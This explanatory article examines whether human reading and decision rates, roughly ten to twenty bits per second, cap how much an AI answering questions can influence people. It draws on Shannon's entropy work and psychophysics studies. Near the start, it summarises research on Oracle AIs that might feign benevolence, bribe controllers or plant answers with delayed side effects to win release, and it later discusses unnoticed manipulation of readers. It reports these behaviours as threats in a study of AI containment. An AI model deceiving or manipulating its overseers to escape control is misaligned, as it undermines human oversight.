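# Human reading and thinking speed as a limit on the influence of AI advice

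## What is an AI advice channel, and how is information measured in it?

An AI advice channel is an arrangement in which an AI system affects the world only through what people read and then do. A person asks a question, reads some or all of the system's answer, and then acts, for example by taking or not taking a drug, signing a contract, or editing a spreadsheet. The system does not move money or run programs itself. Everyday chatbot use comes close to this, as long as the person carries out the actions by hand.

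Some researchers have proposed restricting advanced AI to answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined such a system, which they call an Oracle AI, in *Thinking inside the box*. They worried that a machine far more intelligent than people would have great power to direct the future, possibly towards flawed goals. A general solution to this problem was proving harder than expected, and restricting the AI to answering questions looked like a more modest target. They concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

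The remaining danger lies in the answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume perfect confinement and point out that a sufficiently skilled system might still trick or persuade its controllers into giving it more control. It might, for instance, feign benevolence, offer bribes, or give answers whose side effects lead to its release much later. One of their remedies is to shrink the answers, because a system that can output only "yes" or "no" has very little room to manipulate its controllers.

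That remedy limits what the machine may write, but its reader is slow too. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people select their actions at only about ten bits per second. A language model can produce text much faster than anyone can read it. So every advice channel may already contain a limit that nobody designed, which depends on the reader's rate and hardly at all on the length of the text. We need units of information to ask whether that limit is real, how much an AI could steer people within it, and where automation removes it.

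### The units

The units come from the engineer Claude Shannon. His *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) extended earlier work on signalling to cover noise in the channel and the use of a message's statistical structure to shorten its encoding. Both matter for advice because readers misread things and most of what they read is partly predictable.

A **bit** is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Seeing how a fair coin landed yields one bit. Each further bit doubles the number of possibilities one can distinguish, so in the game of Twenty Questions, as Zheng and Meister note, twenty well-designed yes-or-no questions can single out one item among 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to settle. When the possibilities are not equally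 likely, learning that an outcome of probability *p* has occurred yields −log₂ *p* bits, so a surprising outcome yields more information than an expected one.

**Entropy** is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which of several possible messages or actions will occur:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

If an assistant answers "yes" to nine out of ten yes-or-no questions, the entropy of its next answer is about 0.47 bits. If the two answers were equally likely, the entropy would be 1 bit.

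**Mutual information** is how many bits of uncertainty about one thing are removed by knowing another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

Here H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose a patient must choose among four treatments, and an outsider considers all four equally likely, both as the AI's recommendation and as her choice. Her choice then has an entropy of 2 bits. If she always follows the recommendation, the mutual information between the text and her choice is 2 bits, and if she ignores it, the mutual information is zero. If she follows the recommendation half the time and otherwise picks at random from all four, she ends up with the recommended treatment five times out of eight, but the mutual information is only about 0.45 bits.

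Mutual information measures how closely two things vary together, not why they do, so it is not a measure of influence. If an AI correctly predicts what the patient would have chosen anyway and recommends exactly that, the mutual information is also 2 bits, even though the advice changed nothing. To measure influence, one has to vary the text while holding the rest of her situation fixed, and see how much her action varies with the text.

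**Channel capacity** is the highest rate at which a link can carry information reliably. A wire that delivers 100 binary digits a second without error has a capacity of 100 bits per second. If noise flips about 11 percent of the digits at random, the capacity drops to about 50. Formally, capacity is the largest mutual information per second between the input and the output, over all the ways a sender might choose the input. It is therefore a property of the link and doesn't depend on what is actually sent.

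### Stored size and information

Computers commonly store plain English at eight binary digits per character, whether the character is predictable, like the *u* after a *q*, or hard to guess, like the first letter of an unfamiliar name. A file that holds the letter A five thousand times takes up as much room as a five-thousand-character essay, although a short phrase describes it completely. Stored size differs from information because it depends on the format, whereas information depends on how many different messages could have arrived and how likely each of them was. Compressing a text file removes part of this difference.

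*Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951) defines the entropy of a language as the average number of binary digits needed per letter when text is encoded in the most efficient way. If English used 26 letters and a space, all equally likely, its entropy would be 4.76 bits per letter. The real figure is lower because some letters are more common than others and because each letter depends partly on its neighbours, but tables of letter combinations soon become unmanageable. An earlier estimate, which accounted for patterns of up to eight letters, was roughly 2.3 bits per letter. To include longer patterns that run through phrases and sentences, Shannon relied on the enormous implicit knowledge that speakers have of their language's statistics.

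The method was a guessing game. In the simplest version, a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time and learned the correct character after each mistake. In one passage of 129 characters, the subject got 89 right. The mistakes clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables. For example, the subject missed the first three letters of "oblong" and then got the rest. In a second version, the subject kept guessing until they got the right character, and the experimenter recorded the number of guesses. In one such trial of 102 characters, the subject got 79 on the first guess and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

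The step from these scores to bits is ingenious. Imagine an identical twin of the guesser, who would make exactly the same guesses in the same circumstances. Given only the list of guess numbers, the twin could rebuild the whole passage. The list therefore holds the same information as the passage, and because it consists mostly of ones, it is far easier to compress. If *q*ᵢ is the share of characters that the subject found on the *i*-th guess, the entropy per character lies between two bounds:

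$$\sum_i i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; H \;\le\; -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

Shannon ran the experiment on samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the subject could see about 100 preceding characters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The familiar figure of about one bit per character comes from this experiment. The sample was small, and the proof of the lower bound holds only for a perfect predictor, though Shannon's rough calculations suggested that the bound also holds for imperfect human predictors. Shannon also noted that newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry are generally harder to guess than ordinary literary prose.

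Language models have since made it possible to repeat the exercise on a much larger scale, because they are trained to do the same task. A model reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word, typically four or five characters long). Researchers take the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next and average −log₂ *p* over many texts. This average is an upper bound on the true entropy, since a better predictor could only lower it.

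Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, did this with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 925 short stories posted on Reddit. They report 2.56 nats per token. A nat is the equivalent of a bit with natural logarithms and is worth about 1.44 bits, so this is 3.7 bits per token. At the three to four characters per token that they assume, this is 0.92 to 1.23 bits per character, close to the figure from 1951.

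Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used four models to estimate the bits per character in web pages, encyclopedia articles, news, narratives and poems. For web text, the estimates with 100 characters of context were within Shannon's bounds. They kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, partly because a growing share of tokens became almost certain once the model had seen enough of the document. Poetry was harder to predict, and its estimates seemed to level off. One bit per character is therefore a reasonable round number for a reader a few lines into an ordinary text, but probably too high for the later pages of a long one.

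### A thousand-word answer

Suppose an AI writes an answer of 1,000 words, or 5,000 characters at the usual convention of five characters per word. Stored as plain text, the answer occupies 40,000 bits. At one bit per character, it carries about 5,000 bits of information. The table shows how this number falls as the predictor knows more.

| What the predictor knows | Bits per character | Bits in 5,000 characters |
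|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain text file) | 8 | 40,000 |
| Only that there are 27 possible characters | 4.76 | 23,800 |
| How common each character is | 4.03 | 20,150 |
| The preceding character as well | 3.32 | 16,600 |
| About 100 preceding characters (human guesser) | 0.6 to 1.3 | 3,000 to 6,500 |
| All the preceding text (Llama-3.3-70B, fiction) | 0.92 to 1.23 | about 4,600 to 6,200 |

The estimates in the last two rows come from human-written prose, and an AI's answer may be more predictable. Zhong and colleagues compared four kinds of text and found the lowest entropy in AI-generated children's stories, below children's stories by human authors. This is weak evidence about advice, though, because the AI-generated stories use a deliberately simple vocabulary.

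The reader is a larger source of uncertainty. The file is 40,000 bits whoever opens it, but the 5,000-bit figure depends on how much of the answer the reader can already predict. The count is lower for a cardiologist who asks about a common heart drug, because she could have written half the answer herself. It is almost zero for someone who read the identical answer yesterday and remembers it. A person who knows no English can predict hardly anything beyond the letter frequencies, so the page holds perhaps 20,000 bits for them, even though they can't understand or use the text.

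Lappin and Bell (2021) argue in *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* that information is a relation between two things and cannot be located in either alone. In vision, for example, the same scene offers different information to observers with different purposes and background knowledge. Lappin and Bell add that Shannon's theory assumes that sender and receiver both know the possible signals in advance. An advice channel meets that condition only roughly. The reader knows the language and the question, but may never have considered some of the options the answer proposes.

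The number of bits changes again between reading and acting. Suppose the thousand words went to the patient, who has four treatments to choose from, and end in a recommendation. The text carries about 5,000 bits for a typical reader, but her choice has an entropy of at most 2 bits, so the mutual information between the text and the choice cannot exceed 2 bits, however long or eloquent the text is. If she also explains the reasoning to her sister, or changes her diet because of it, more of the text's information affects her actions and the count rises.

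## Where does the figure of ten bits per second come from?

The figure is based on about seventy years of measurements. Within a few years of Shannon's 1948 paper, psychologists began to treat a person as a communication channel, with what the person saw as the input and their response as the output. They counted how many different responses a task might have required, converted the count to bits, and divided by the time the person took. Zheng and Meister later applied much the same method to typists, video-game players and memory champions.

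### Reaction times and aimed movements

W. E. Hick's 1952 experiment used up to ten lamps, each with its own key. The lamps flashed in random order, and the subject pressed the matching key. Zheng and Meister recount that reaction time grew only with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so going from two lamps to four added about as much time as going from four to eight.

Each of those doublings adds one bit to the choice, so a logarithmic curve means that people gain information at a steady rate. In 1953 Ray Hyman repeated the experiment, expressed the choices in bits, and found a straight line:

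$$\text{reaction time} = a + b\,H$$

Here *H* is the entropy of the choice, *b* is the extra time per bit, and *a* is the time needed to see a lamp and move a finger, regardless of the number of lamps. The rate of information gain, 1/*b*, was about 5 bits per second, so each extra bit took about a fifth of a second. Later variants of the experiment gave rates from a few bits per second to ten. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) point out the equation's odd implication that the rate stays the same however difficult the task is.

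Pressing a key takes little precision. To measure precision, Fitts (1954), in *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System*, had sixteen male students tap two metal plates alternately with a stylus. They scored as many hits as they could in 15 seconds, with instructions to put accuracy before speed. The plates were between a quarter of an inch and two inches wide, and their centres were between 2 and 16 inches apart. The students always knew which plate came next, so they had nothing to choose in Hick's sense. Fitts located the information in the aim, because a long movement that ends on a narrow plate picks out a small region from a wide range of possible endpoints. For a distance *A* between the centres and a plate width *W*, the difficulty in bits is

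$$I_d = \log_2\frac{2A}{W}$$

so halving the plate or doubling the distance adds one bit. Dividing by the average time per movement gives a rate. With quarter-inch plates 16 inches apart, for example, each tap counts as 7 bits and took 0.731 seconds, which makes 9.6 bits per second.

Fitts tried sixteen combinations of width and distance. The time per movement varied fourfold between them, yet in fifteen of the sixteen the rate stayed between 9.4 and 11.5 bits per second. The easiest combination, with wide plates side by side, gave a rate of 5.6. A stylus sixteen times as heavy lowered the rates only slightly. When other students moved plastic washers from one pin to another, the rates ranged from 7.5 to 10.4. Zheng and Meister put the best performance across Fitts's tasks at 10 to 12 bits per second.

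The steadiness of these rates is more impressive than their level, which depends partly on the formula. Leaving out the factor of 2 would take one bit off every tap. Fitts also noted that the task sets only a minimum for precision. A student who lands near the middle of the plate every time exceeds that minimum, but the formula doesn't count the extra precision.

Lam and Zénon's own experiment also casts doubt on whether the rate is steady. Eleven people used a joystick to follow a target that moved along a line on a screen. Some of its movement was predictable, so people could track it without reacting to anything new. Lam and Zénon separated this part from the corrections that people made in response to surprises, which for most people lagged about a quarter of a second behind the target. The corrections carried between 1 and 12 bits per second, and the rate rose as the target became harder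 to predict. The top of that range agrees with Fitts. Lam and Zénon think this variation suggests that people put in effort in proportion to how much it improves their performance.

### Random scores and random words

People might do much better at something they have practised for years than with unfamiliar equipment such as lamps and metal plates. In the early 1950s the biologist Henry Quastler asked pianists to sight-read randomly generated scores as quickly and accurately as they could, and computed their performance in bits per second (*Two Musical Episodes at the Piano Keyboard*, 2021). Random scores make the bits easy to count, because the number of bits per note follows directly from the number of notes the experimenter allowed. In a real sonata a trained pianist can guess many of the notes, so each note carries an unknown and probably small number of bits. *Human Performance in Information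 Transmission* (Quastler and Wulff, 1955), a technical report sponsored by the American armed forces, extended this work to other "overlearned" activities, meaning skills that people have practised far beyond mastery.

Reading aloud is an overlearned skill for most people. In *Reading Rates and the Information Rate of a Human Channel*, Pierce and Karlin (1957) measured how fast people could transmit information by reading, without extra training. Their subjects read typed lists of 60 words aloud as fast as possible. The experimenters picked each word at random from a vocabulary of *n* words, so each correctly read word transmitted log₂ *n* bits. Errors were too rare to matter much.

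Pierce and Karlin measured 40 to 50 bits per second for reading aloud, and found that this generally agreed with earlier reading experiments, including those of Quastler and Wulff. A rate this high requires a large vocabulary. If the words on a list are drawn from a set of 1,024, each word carries 10 bits, and reading four words a second gives 40 bits per second. If they are drawn from a set of two, each word carries only one bit, and a reader would have to say forty words a second to reach the same rate, which nobody can do. Reading aloud therefore has no single rate in bits, unlike responding to Hick's lamps, where people took longer in proportion to the number of bits in each choice.

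Reading may be so much faster than the lamp task because a reader can look at the next word while still saying the current one, whereas Hick's subjects could not prepare for a lamp that had not yet flashed. It may also help that the link between a printed word and its sound is far more familiar than the link between a lamp and a key. Whatever the reason, this result is hard to reconcile with a general ceiling of ten bits per second. The words were random, so readers could not rely on the predictability of English, and they had to see each word and say it aloud.

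Pierce and Karlin, who had a practical interest in the number, compared it with the capacity of a telephone channel (about 50,000 bits per second) and a television channel (about 50 million). They called the discrepancy "provocative".

### What counts as an action

Zheng and Meister returned to that discrepancy in a review in the journal *Neuron* in December 2024. They converted published results and competition records to bits per second under one definition, and ran no new experiments. In *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, The Transmitter's interview with her and Meister, Zheng recalls that the first few estimates did not convince her until she found similarly small numbers in almost every behaviour she checked.

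The definition starts from an observer's uncertainty about what a person will do in the next second. One could film many one-second stretches of behaviour, sort them into distinct actions, and compute the entropy of the action, H(A). But the result depends on how finely the actions are sorted. If a person scratches a toe, an observer who records the hand's position to the nearest micron can distinguish vastly more movements than one who records it to the nearest centimetre, and so computes a higher entropy for the same behaviour. Without some rule about which differences matter, behaviour has no definite information rate.

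A task supplies the rule. For a typist who copies a manuscript, different keys are different actions. Whether a keystroke takes 91 or 92 milliseconds makes no difference to the copy, so Zheng and Meister treat the timing as noise, along with the force of the stroke. They then define the rate as

$$I = H(A) - H(A\mid C)$$

where *A* is the action in the next second and *C* is the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done up to that point. This is the mutual information between action and context, and it measures **human throughput**: the rate, in bits per second, at which a person selects task-relevant actions from the possible ones.

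If the typist makes no mistakes, anyone who can see the manuscript can predict every keystroke, so H(A | C) is zero and the throughput equals H(A). Mistakes make the keystrokes less predictable, which raises H(A | C) and lowers the throughput, as noise lowers the capacity of a wire.

The context *C* includes what the typist has already typed, so an observer who doesn't know the context would be uncertain about letters that the earlier text makes obvious. At Shannon's older figure of 2.3 bits per letter, which covers only short-range patterns, that observer would face more than 20 bits of uncertainty about the next ten keystrokes, compared with about 10 for someone who has followed the text. Zheng and Meister use the lower number, so in effect they condition both terms of the formula on the text so far. This seems right, since a letter that anyone could have guessed involves very little selection.

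Requiring a task also limits what the measure covers. Zheng and Meister say that all their examples have some criterion for a correct solution, and that throughput would be hard to define for dancing or dreaming. Advice often lacks a correct answer. One can still apply the measure by fixing the options in advance, as with the patient choosing among four treatments, and ignoring everything else she does, such as how she phrases the decision to her doctor. Whoever lists the options then also sets the maximum number of bits in her choice.

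### Typing, cubes and cards

Zheng and Meister's main example is an advanced typist who copies text at 120 words per minute, or two words per second. With five characters per word and one bit per character, this gives

$$I = 2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

Meister explained to The Transmitter that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. That is roughly 2<sup>10</sup> possibilities, or ten bits.

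The typing speed of two words per second comes from observation, but the one bit per character is Shannon's round number. With Shannon's bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits, the same typist's throughput would be between 6 and 13 bits per second. At one bit per character, someone who types half as fast would produce 5 bits per second. If all 27 characters were equally likely, ten keystrokes a second would amount to almost 48 bits, but nobody types random characters that fast. Zheng and Meister note that expert typists slow down drastically when copying random strings, which is good evidence that they rely on the predictability of the text.

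Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low rate, because speech, which uses muscles that evolved for communication, isn't much faster. The recommended pace for narrating an instructional presentation is 160 words per minute, or about 13 bits per second. Zheng and Meister then looked for a task that separates taking in information from acting on it. They chose blindfolded speedcubing, in which the competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold, and solves the cube from memory.

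A cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible arrangements, so identifying one of them takes 65 bits. (Zheng and Meister print 10<sup>16</sup>, evidently a slip, because their 65 bits match the larger number.) In a world-record solve of 12.78 seconds, the American teenager Tommy Cherry spent about 5.5 seconds on inspection:

$$\frac{65\ \text{bits}}{5.5\ \text{s}} \approx 11.8\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

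Top competitors divide their time about equally between looking and turning. Zheng and Meister argue that turning would take up much more of the total if the hands were the bottleneck. The argument is reasonable, but the two phases happen one after the other, and over the whole 12.78 seconds, from the first look to the finished cube, the rate is only about 5 bits per second.

The inspection phase has a complication of its own, since the competitor must hold the arrangement in memory for several seconds. Perhaps storing is slow and seeing is fast. Zheng and Meister could not find a way to measure perception without any memory, so they looked at what happens when people have to remember for much longer. In the memory contest Speed Cards, players study a shuffled deck and start to reproduce its order five minutes after first seeing it. A deck has 52! possible orders, or about 2<sup>226</sup>,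 and the 2018 record holder needed 12.74 seconds of study:

$$\frac{226\ \text{bits}}{12.74\ \text{s}} \approx 17.7\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

In another contest, 5 Minute Binary, players study pages of random zeros and ones for five minutes and then write down what they remember. The record is 1,467 digits, or 4.9 bits per second. Zheng and Meister conclude that the rate stays within a factor of two of ten bits per second even when the required memory span grows from ten seconds to 300.

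The two memory records differ by more than a factor of three in bits per second, though. They are much closer in items per second, at 4.1 cards and 4.9 binary digits, but a card carries more bits than a binary digit. As with Pierce and Karlin's word lists, the rate in bits depends heavily on how many alternatives each item rules out.

Reports of photographic memory would contradict these numbers if they were true. In 1970 two researchers described a woman who looked at a pattern of 10,000 random dots with one eye and, on a different day, at a matching pattern with the other. She could apparently combine the two in her mind and see an image that neither pattern shows alone. At two minutes per pattern, this would mean taking in nearly 100 bits per second. No supporting reports have appeared, and people with such an ability ought to win every memory contest. Zheng and Meister also consider an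 artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. They suppose that he reproduces 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, without error. That is 10,000 bits from 45 minutes of viewing, or about 4 bits per second.

### From 5 to 50 bits per second

Zheng and Meister collect twelve activities in a table, shown here in order of rate.

| Activity | Time scale | Bits per second |
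|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing a key in response to a lamp | minutes | about 5 |
| Tetris, top players | minutes | about 7 |
| Typing English | minutes to hours | 10 |
| StarCraft, professional players | minutes | 10 |
| Aimed movements in the laboratory | about 15 seconds | 10 to 12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 12.78 seconds (whole solve) | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | minutes to hours | about 13 |
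| Memorising a deck of cards | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | minutes | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, 17 languages | under 1 minute | 39 |
| Recognising objects | half a second | 30 to 50 |

Nine of the twelve entries are below 20 bits per second. Ten bits per second is a fair summary of these nine, but the highest of the twelve entries is ten times the lowest. Someone who reads advice for one minute would take in 300 bits at 5 bits per second and 3,000 bits at 50.

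Among the entries near the top, the figure for speech comes from an analysis of recordings in 17 languages. It includes much of the redundancy of language, so the true rate is lower. The reading figure counts every character as one bit. The highest entry comes from a 1956 experiment in which people saw 16 line drawings for half a second. All fifty participants recognised at least one drawing, most recognised two, and one person once recognised three. If each drawing could show any of 1,000 common objects, recognising two gives 20 bits, and dividing by half a second gives 40 bits per second. But people could keep working out what they had seen after the drawings disappeared, and including that time would lower the rate.

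Some of the lower entries, by contrast, may be too low. For Tetris, Zheng and Meister assume 36 possible placements per piece and three to four pieces per second, which gives 16 to 21 bits per second, not the 7 in their table. For StarCraft, a fast strategy game, they credit a champion with one bit per action. At the peak rate of 1,000 actions per minute, this gives 16.7 bits per second, but the table lists 10. They describe many of their numbers as rough estimates, probably reliable to within a factor of two either way. Such errors make little difference to comparisons with the senses, which involve factors of many millions, but a factor of two or three matters more when setting a ceiling on what a reader can absorb from an AI's answer.

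Most of the entries also describe people at or near their best, including several record holders. Zheng and Meister think that people need the full ten bits per second only in worst-case situations. For the tasks these entries cover, ten is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an average.

### A billion bits in, ten bits out

The **sensory input rate** is the rate at which the sense organs gather data. Zheng and Meister base their estimate on the cones, the cells in the eye that account for almost all daytime vision. A cone's electrical signal ranges over about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, so it can take roughly 100 distinguishable levels. It can change about 20 times per second. A standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel then gives

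$$20 \times \log_2(100^2) \approx 270\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

for one cone, and about 1.6 billion bits per second for the six million cones in one eye. Rounded to a billion and divided by ten, this yields what Zheng and Meister call the sifting number, 10<sup>8</sup>: for every bit that guides behaviour, the senses gather a hundred million.

The gap between the two sides of this ratio comes partly from how they are defined. Zheng and Meister count every level that a cone could signal under ideal conditions, whether or not it matters, but they count only the behavioural information that matters for the task. The gap also shrinks before the signal leaves the eye, because the optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits per second. It has about a million fibres, each of which fires at most about 50 times per second under strong stimulation and conveys about 2 bits each time.

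*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites recordings from guinea-pig retinas that, scaled up to the human eye, suggest a still lower figure of about 10 million bits per second. The physiologist Manfred Zimmermann gave the same figure for vision in a table from the 1980s, with one million for touch and much less for hearing, smell and taste. He put the maximum for conscious processing at about 40 bits per second. The science writer Tor Nørretranders popularised that estimate, which circulated long before Zheng and Meister's review.

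Zimmermann's estimate of 40 bits per second and Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 are closer than they look. Zimmermann's covers what a person can consciously take in, while Zheng and Meister's covers the actions a person selects, and some of Zheng and Meister's own entries reach 40. Xie and Alanwar consider estimates of this kind accurate to about an order of magnitude, and conclude that the whole conscious stream carries at most a few tens of bits per second. They add that critics dispute the figure of ten as a description of everything the brain does, arguing that it leaves out the unconscious control of movement.

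Even the lowest of these sensory estimates is hundreds of thousands of times larger than the highest estimate for conscious processing or behaviour. Zheng and Meister attribute much of the difference to a switch from parallel to serial processing. The retina sends out a million signals at once, and the visual cortex processes them in about 10,000 modules working in parallel. Further in, the brain seems to do one thing at a time. When two tasks compete, people can begin the second only after a short delay, called the psychological refractory period. At a noisy party we can follow one conversation but not five, even though the ear handles many frequencies in parallel. Chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although considering them all at once would be an enormous advantage under time pressure. A reader who receives ten arguments in one answer presumably has to consider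 them one at a time too.

Serial processing does not explain the number, however, because a serial processor can be very fast. Zheng and Meister consider the usual explanations for the slowness and find none that works. Noisy neurons don't explain it, because a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. There is also little evidence that neurons are largely redundant, with many copies doing the same job. Psychologists often say that tasks compete for a limited resource in the brain, but nobody has identified that resource, and the brain doesn't seem short of neurons. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many findings about simple decisions, and a fruit fly lives its entire life with fewer than 200,000. The human prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions, has about 5,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly.

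Evolution may partly explain the limit. The first brains probably steered small animals towards food, and an animal that can only be in one place needs to choose only one path at a time. Human thought may have inherited this arrangement, but that doesn't explain how the brain maintains it. Zheng and Meister suggest that the neurons are busy switching between subtasks. Everyday activities consist of many brief subtasks (making tea takes about 45), and each needs different parts of the incoming data. They call this suggestion very speculative, and Meister told The Transmitter that the reason for the limit is "fundamentally unexplained".

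The figure of ten bits per second summarizes measurements of particular tasks. No known mechanism explains it, so nobody can derive the rate for a new task from the way the brain works. Zheng and Meister's table has no entry for reading advice and deciding what to do about it.

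## Which rate applies to a person reading an AI's answer?

Someone who reads advice and acts on it both takes in text and selects actions, which researchers have usually measured separately. Published rates for taking in language run from about 13 bits per second (listening) to 45 (fast reading), while most rates for selecting actions are near ten. Some neuroscientists think all of these numbers are far too low for the brain as a whole.

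### Unconscious control of the body

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said that including those signals would produce "a vastly higher bit rate". In 2025 he and J. A. Pruszynski published a comment in *Nature Neuroscience* titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* (Cook, 2026) cites the comment as an example of the resistance to Zheng and Meister's claim.

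How much higher might the rate be? Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, offers a rough calculation. He takes 14 major joint groups (two each of shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles, plus the spine and the neck), allows each of them only ten positions, and records the positions ten times a second. Even this coarse description of posture takes

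$$14 \times \log_2 10 \times 10\ \frac{1}{\text{s}} \approx 465\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

Angle works for Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants with high data rates, so he has a commercial interest in large numbers. His arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every joint can take any position at any moment, regardless of where it was a tenth of a second earlier or what the other joints are doing. A real knee's position depends on where it just was, and when someone is walking, the right leg's position can largely be predicted from the left's. The 465 bits measure the size of an uncompressed record, like the eight bits per character of a plain text file. But Angle points out that people can control many joints to within a degree, which would raise the number.

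Measurements of this kind of control are scarce. Zheng and Meister found no attempt to measure the throughput of even a whole fly, so they calculated a partial figure of 0.62 bits per second from published recordings of a tethered fruit fly, which twists when the scene around it rotates. That is about a hundredth of what a single neuron in a fly's visual system carries about such a movement. But the recordings covered only one dimension of steering, and the human body has more than 200 degrees of freedom. The total for a walking person could exceed ten bits per second even if each degree of freedom carried very little.

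Sauerbrei is therefore probably right about the body. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains how fast movement can coexist with slow decisions. To turn one face of a Rubik's cube, a skilled solver has to position the fingers, steady the grip and make corrections by touch and sight. These movements are quick and precise, but they all carry out one choice, such as "make this turn", and the solver makes only a few such choices a second. Angle describes an imaginary fairground game with the same structure. A player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. The throw takes a lot of skill, but choosing the hoop takes only one bit of information from the picture.

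The body's total information rate has little bearing on how much advice can influence a reader. Her muscles keep her upright and move her eyes along the lines, but hardly any of this activity depends on what the text recommends. Critics of Zheng and Meister largely agree with them about conscious tasks. Sauerbrei called their argument about such tasks "pretty airtight", and Angle's essay uses 10 to 50 bits per second for human behaviour.

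### Influence that the reader does not notice

A related objection matters more for reading. People may absorb a great deal from what they see without being aware of it, and this could shape what they do later. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical black and white stripes. Because the kittens could tilt their heads, they saw lines at up to about 20 degrees from the vertical on either side, a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Their visual cortex partly rewired itself as a result. Even if their brains adapted perfectly to the new range, Zheng and Meister calculate, the kittens learned only

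$$\log_2\frac{180}{40} \approx 2\ \text{bits}$$

from all that visual experience. They think the same holds for other regularities of natural scenes, such as the mix of colours. These regularities are much the same everywhere in the field of view, so the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each point. Zheng and Meister grant that unconscious stimuli might conceivably get around the limit in some other way, but they know of no convincing proposal.

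The two-bit figure is rough. It measures how much the range of angles narrowed, whereas recording both ends of the range to the nearest degree would take about 15 bits. Either number is tiny for an animal's whole upbringing. The larger weakness of the example is that line angles are unusually simple to learn. We can infer nothing from it about balance or walking, which were Sauerbrei's concern, and little about language, which people also learn largely without noticing.

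Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that AI text has this sort of effect. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often became abruptly more common in spontaneous human speech within two years of its release, and few speakers are likely to have adopted them deliberately. A task-based measure would treat these changes as noise, because word choice rarely affects whether the speaker completes the task. Including word choice among the actions would count them, and each choice between two synonyms would then add at most one bit.

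The same reasoning applies to the tone of an answer or the order in which it lists the options. Mutual information between text and action doesn't depend on whether the reader noticed what swayed her. If an unnoticed phrase leads her to switch from one treatment to another, her choice contains no more bits than if a careful argument had persuaded her. Unconscious influence is therefore a reason to make the list of actions inclusive and to doubt that readers can resist manipulation, but it doesn't show that text influences people at hundreds of bits per second.

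### Two estimates of reading speed

Zheng and Meister derive their rate for reading from eye movements. A reader's eyes don't glide along the line. They rest on one spot, jump ahead and rest again, and each rest, or fixation, typically lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds and covers seven to nine letters. Dividing the fewest letters by the longest time, and the most letters by the shortest time, gives

$$\frac{7}{0.25\ \text{s}} = 28\ \frac{\text{letters}}{\text{s}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{9}{0.20\ \text{s}} = 45\ \frac{\text{letters}}{\text{s}}$$

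and at one bit per letter this is 28 to 45 bits per second. The whole page may look sharp, but that impression is misleading. Anyone can check this by staring at one letter and counting how many letters on either side they can still recognise.

The other way to estimate the rate is to time how long people take to read whole texts. Adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, a figure that Xie and Alanwar quote and that comes from the psychologist Marc Brysbaert. With five characters per word and one bit per character,

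$$\frac{238}{60}\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} \approx 20\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

The first estimate is higher because it assumes a reading speed of 336 to 540 words per minute, much faster than most people read. At that speed, every fixation would have to cover seven to nine letters the reader hasn't seen before, and the next fixation would have to start immediately. In practice, the eyes take time to move between fixations, neighbouring fixations overlap, and readers go back when a sentence confuses them. At four or five fixations a second, 238 words per minute works out at four or five new characters per fixation.

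Zheng and Meister's own appendix supports the lower figure. They write that speed readers can triple their rate to as much as 700 words per minute, which implies an ordinary rate of about 233. Xie and Alanwar also report Weisser's estimate of about 18 bits per second for text. So 20 bits per second is the better estimate for an average adult reading an AI's answer from beginning to end, and 28 to 45 is the rate at which the eyes could take in text during an uninterrupted run.

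### From the page to an action

Even 20 bits per second is only the rate at which text passes the reader's eyes. A copy typist turns every character into a keystroke, so each bit of the manuscript affects what she does, whereas a silent reader does nothing with most of the characters.

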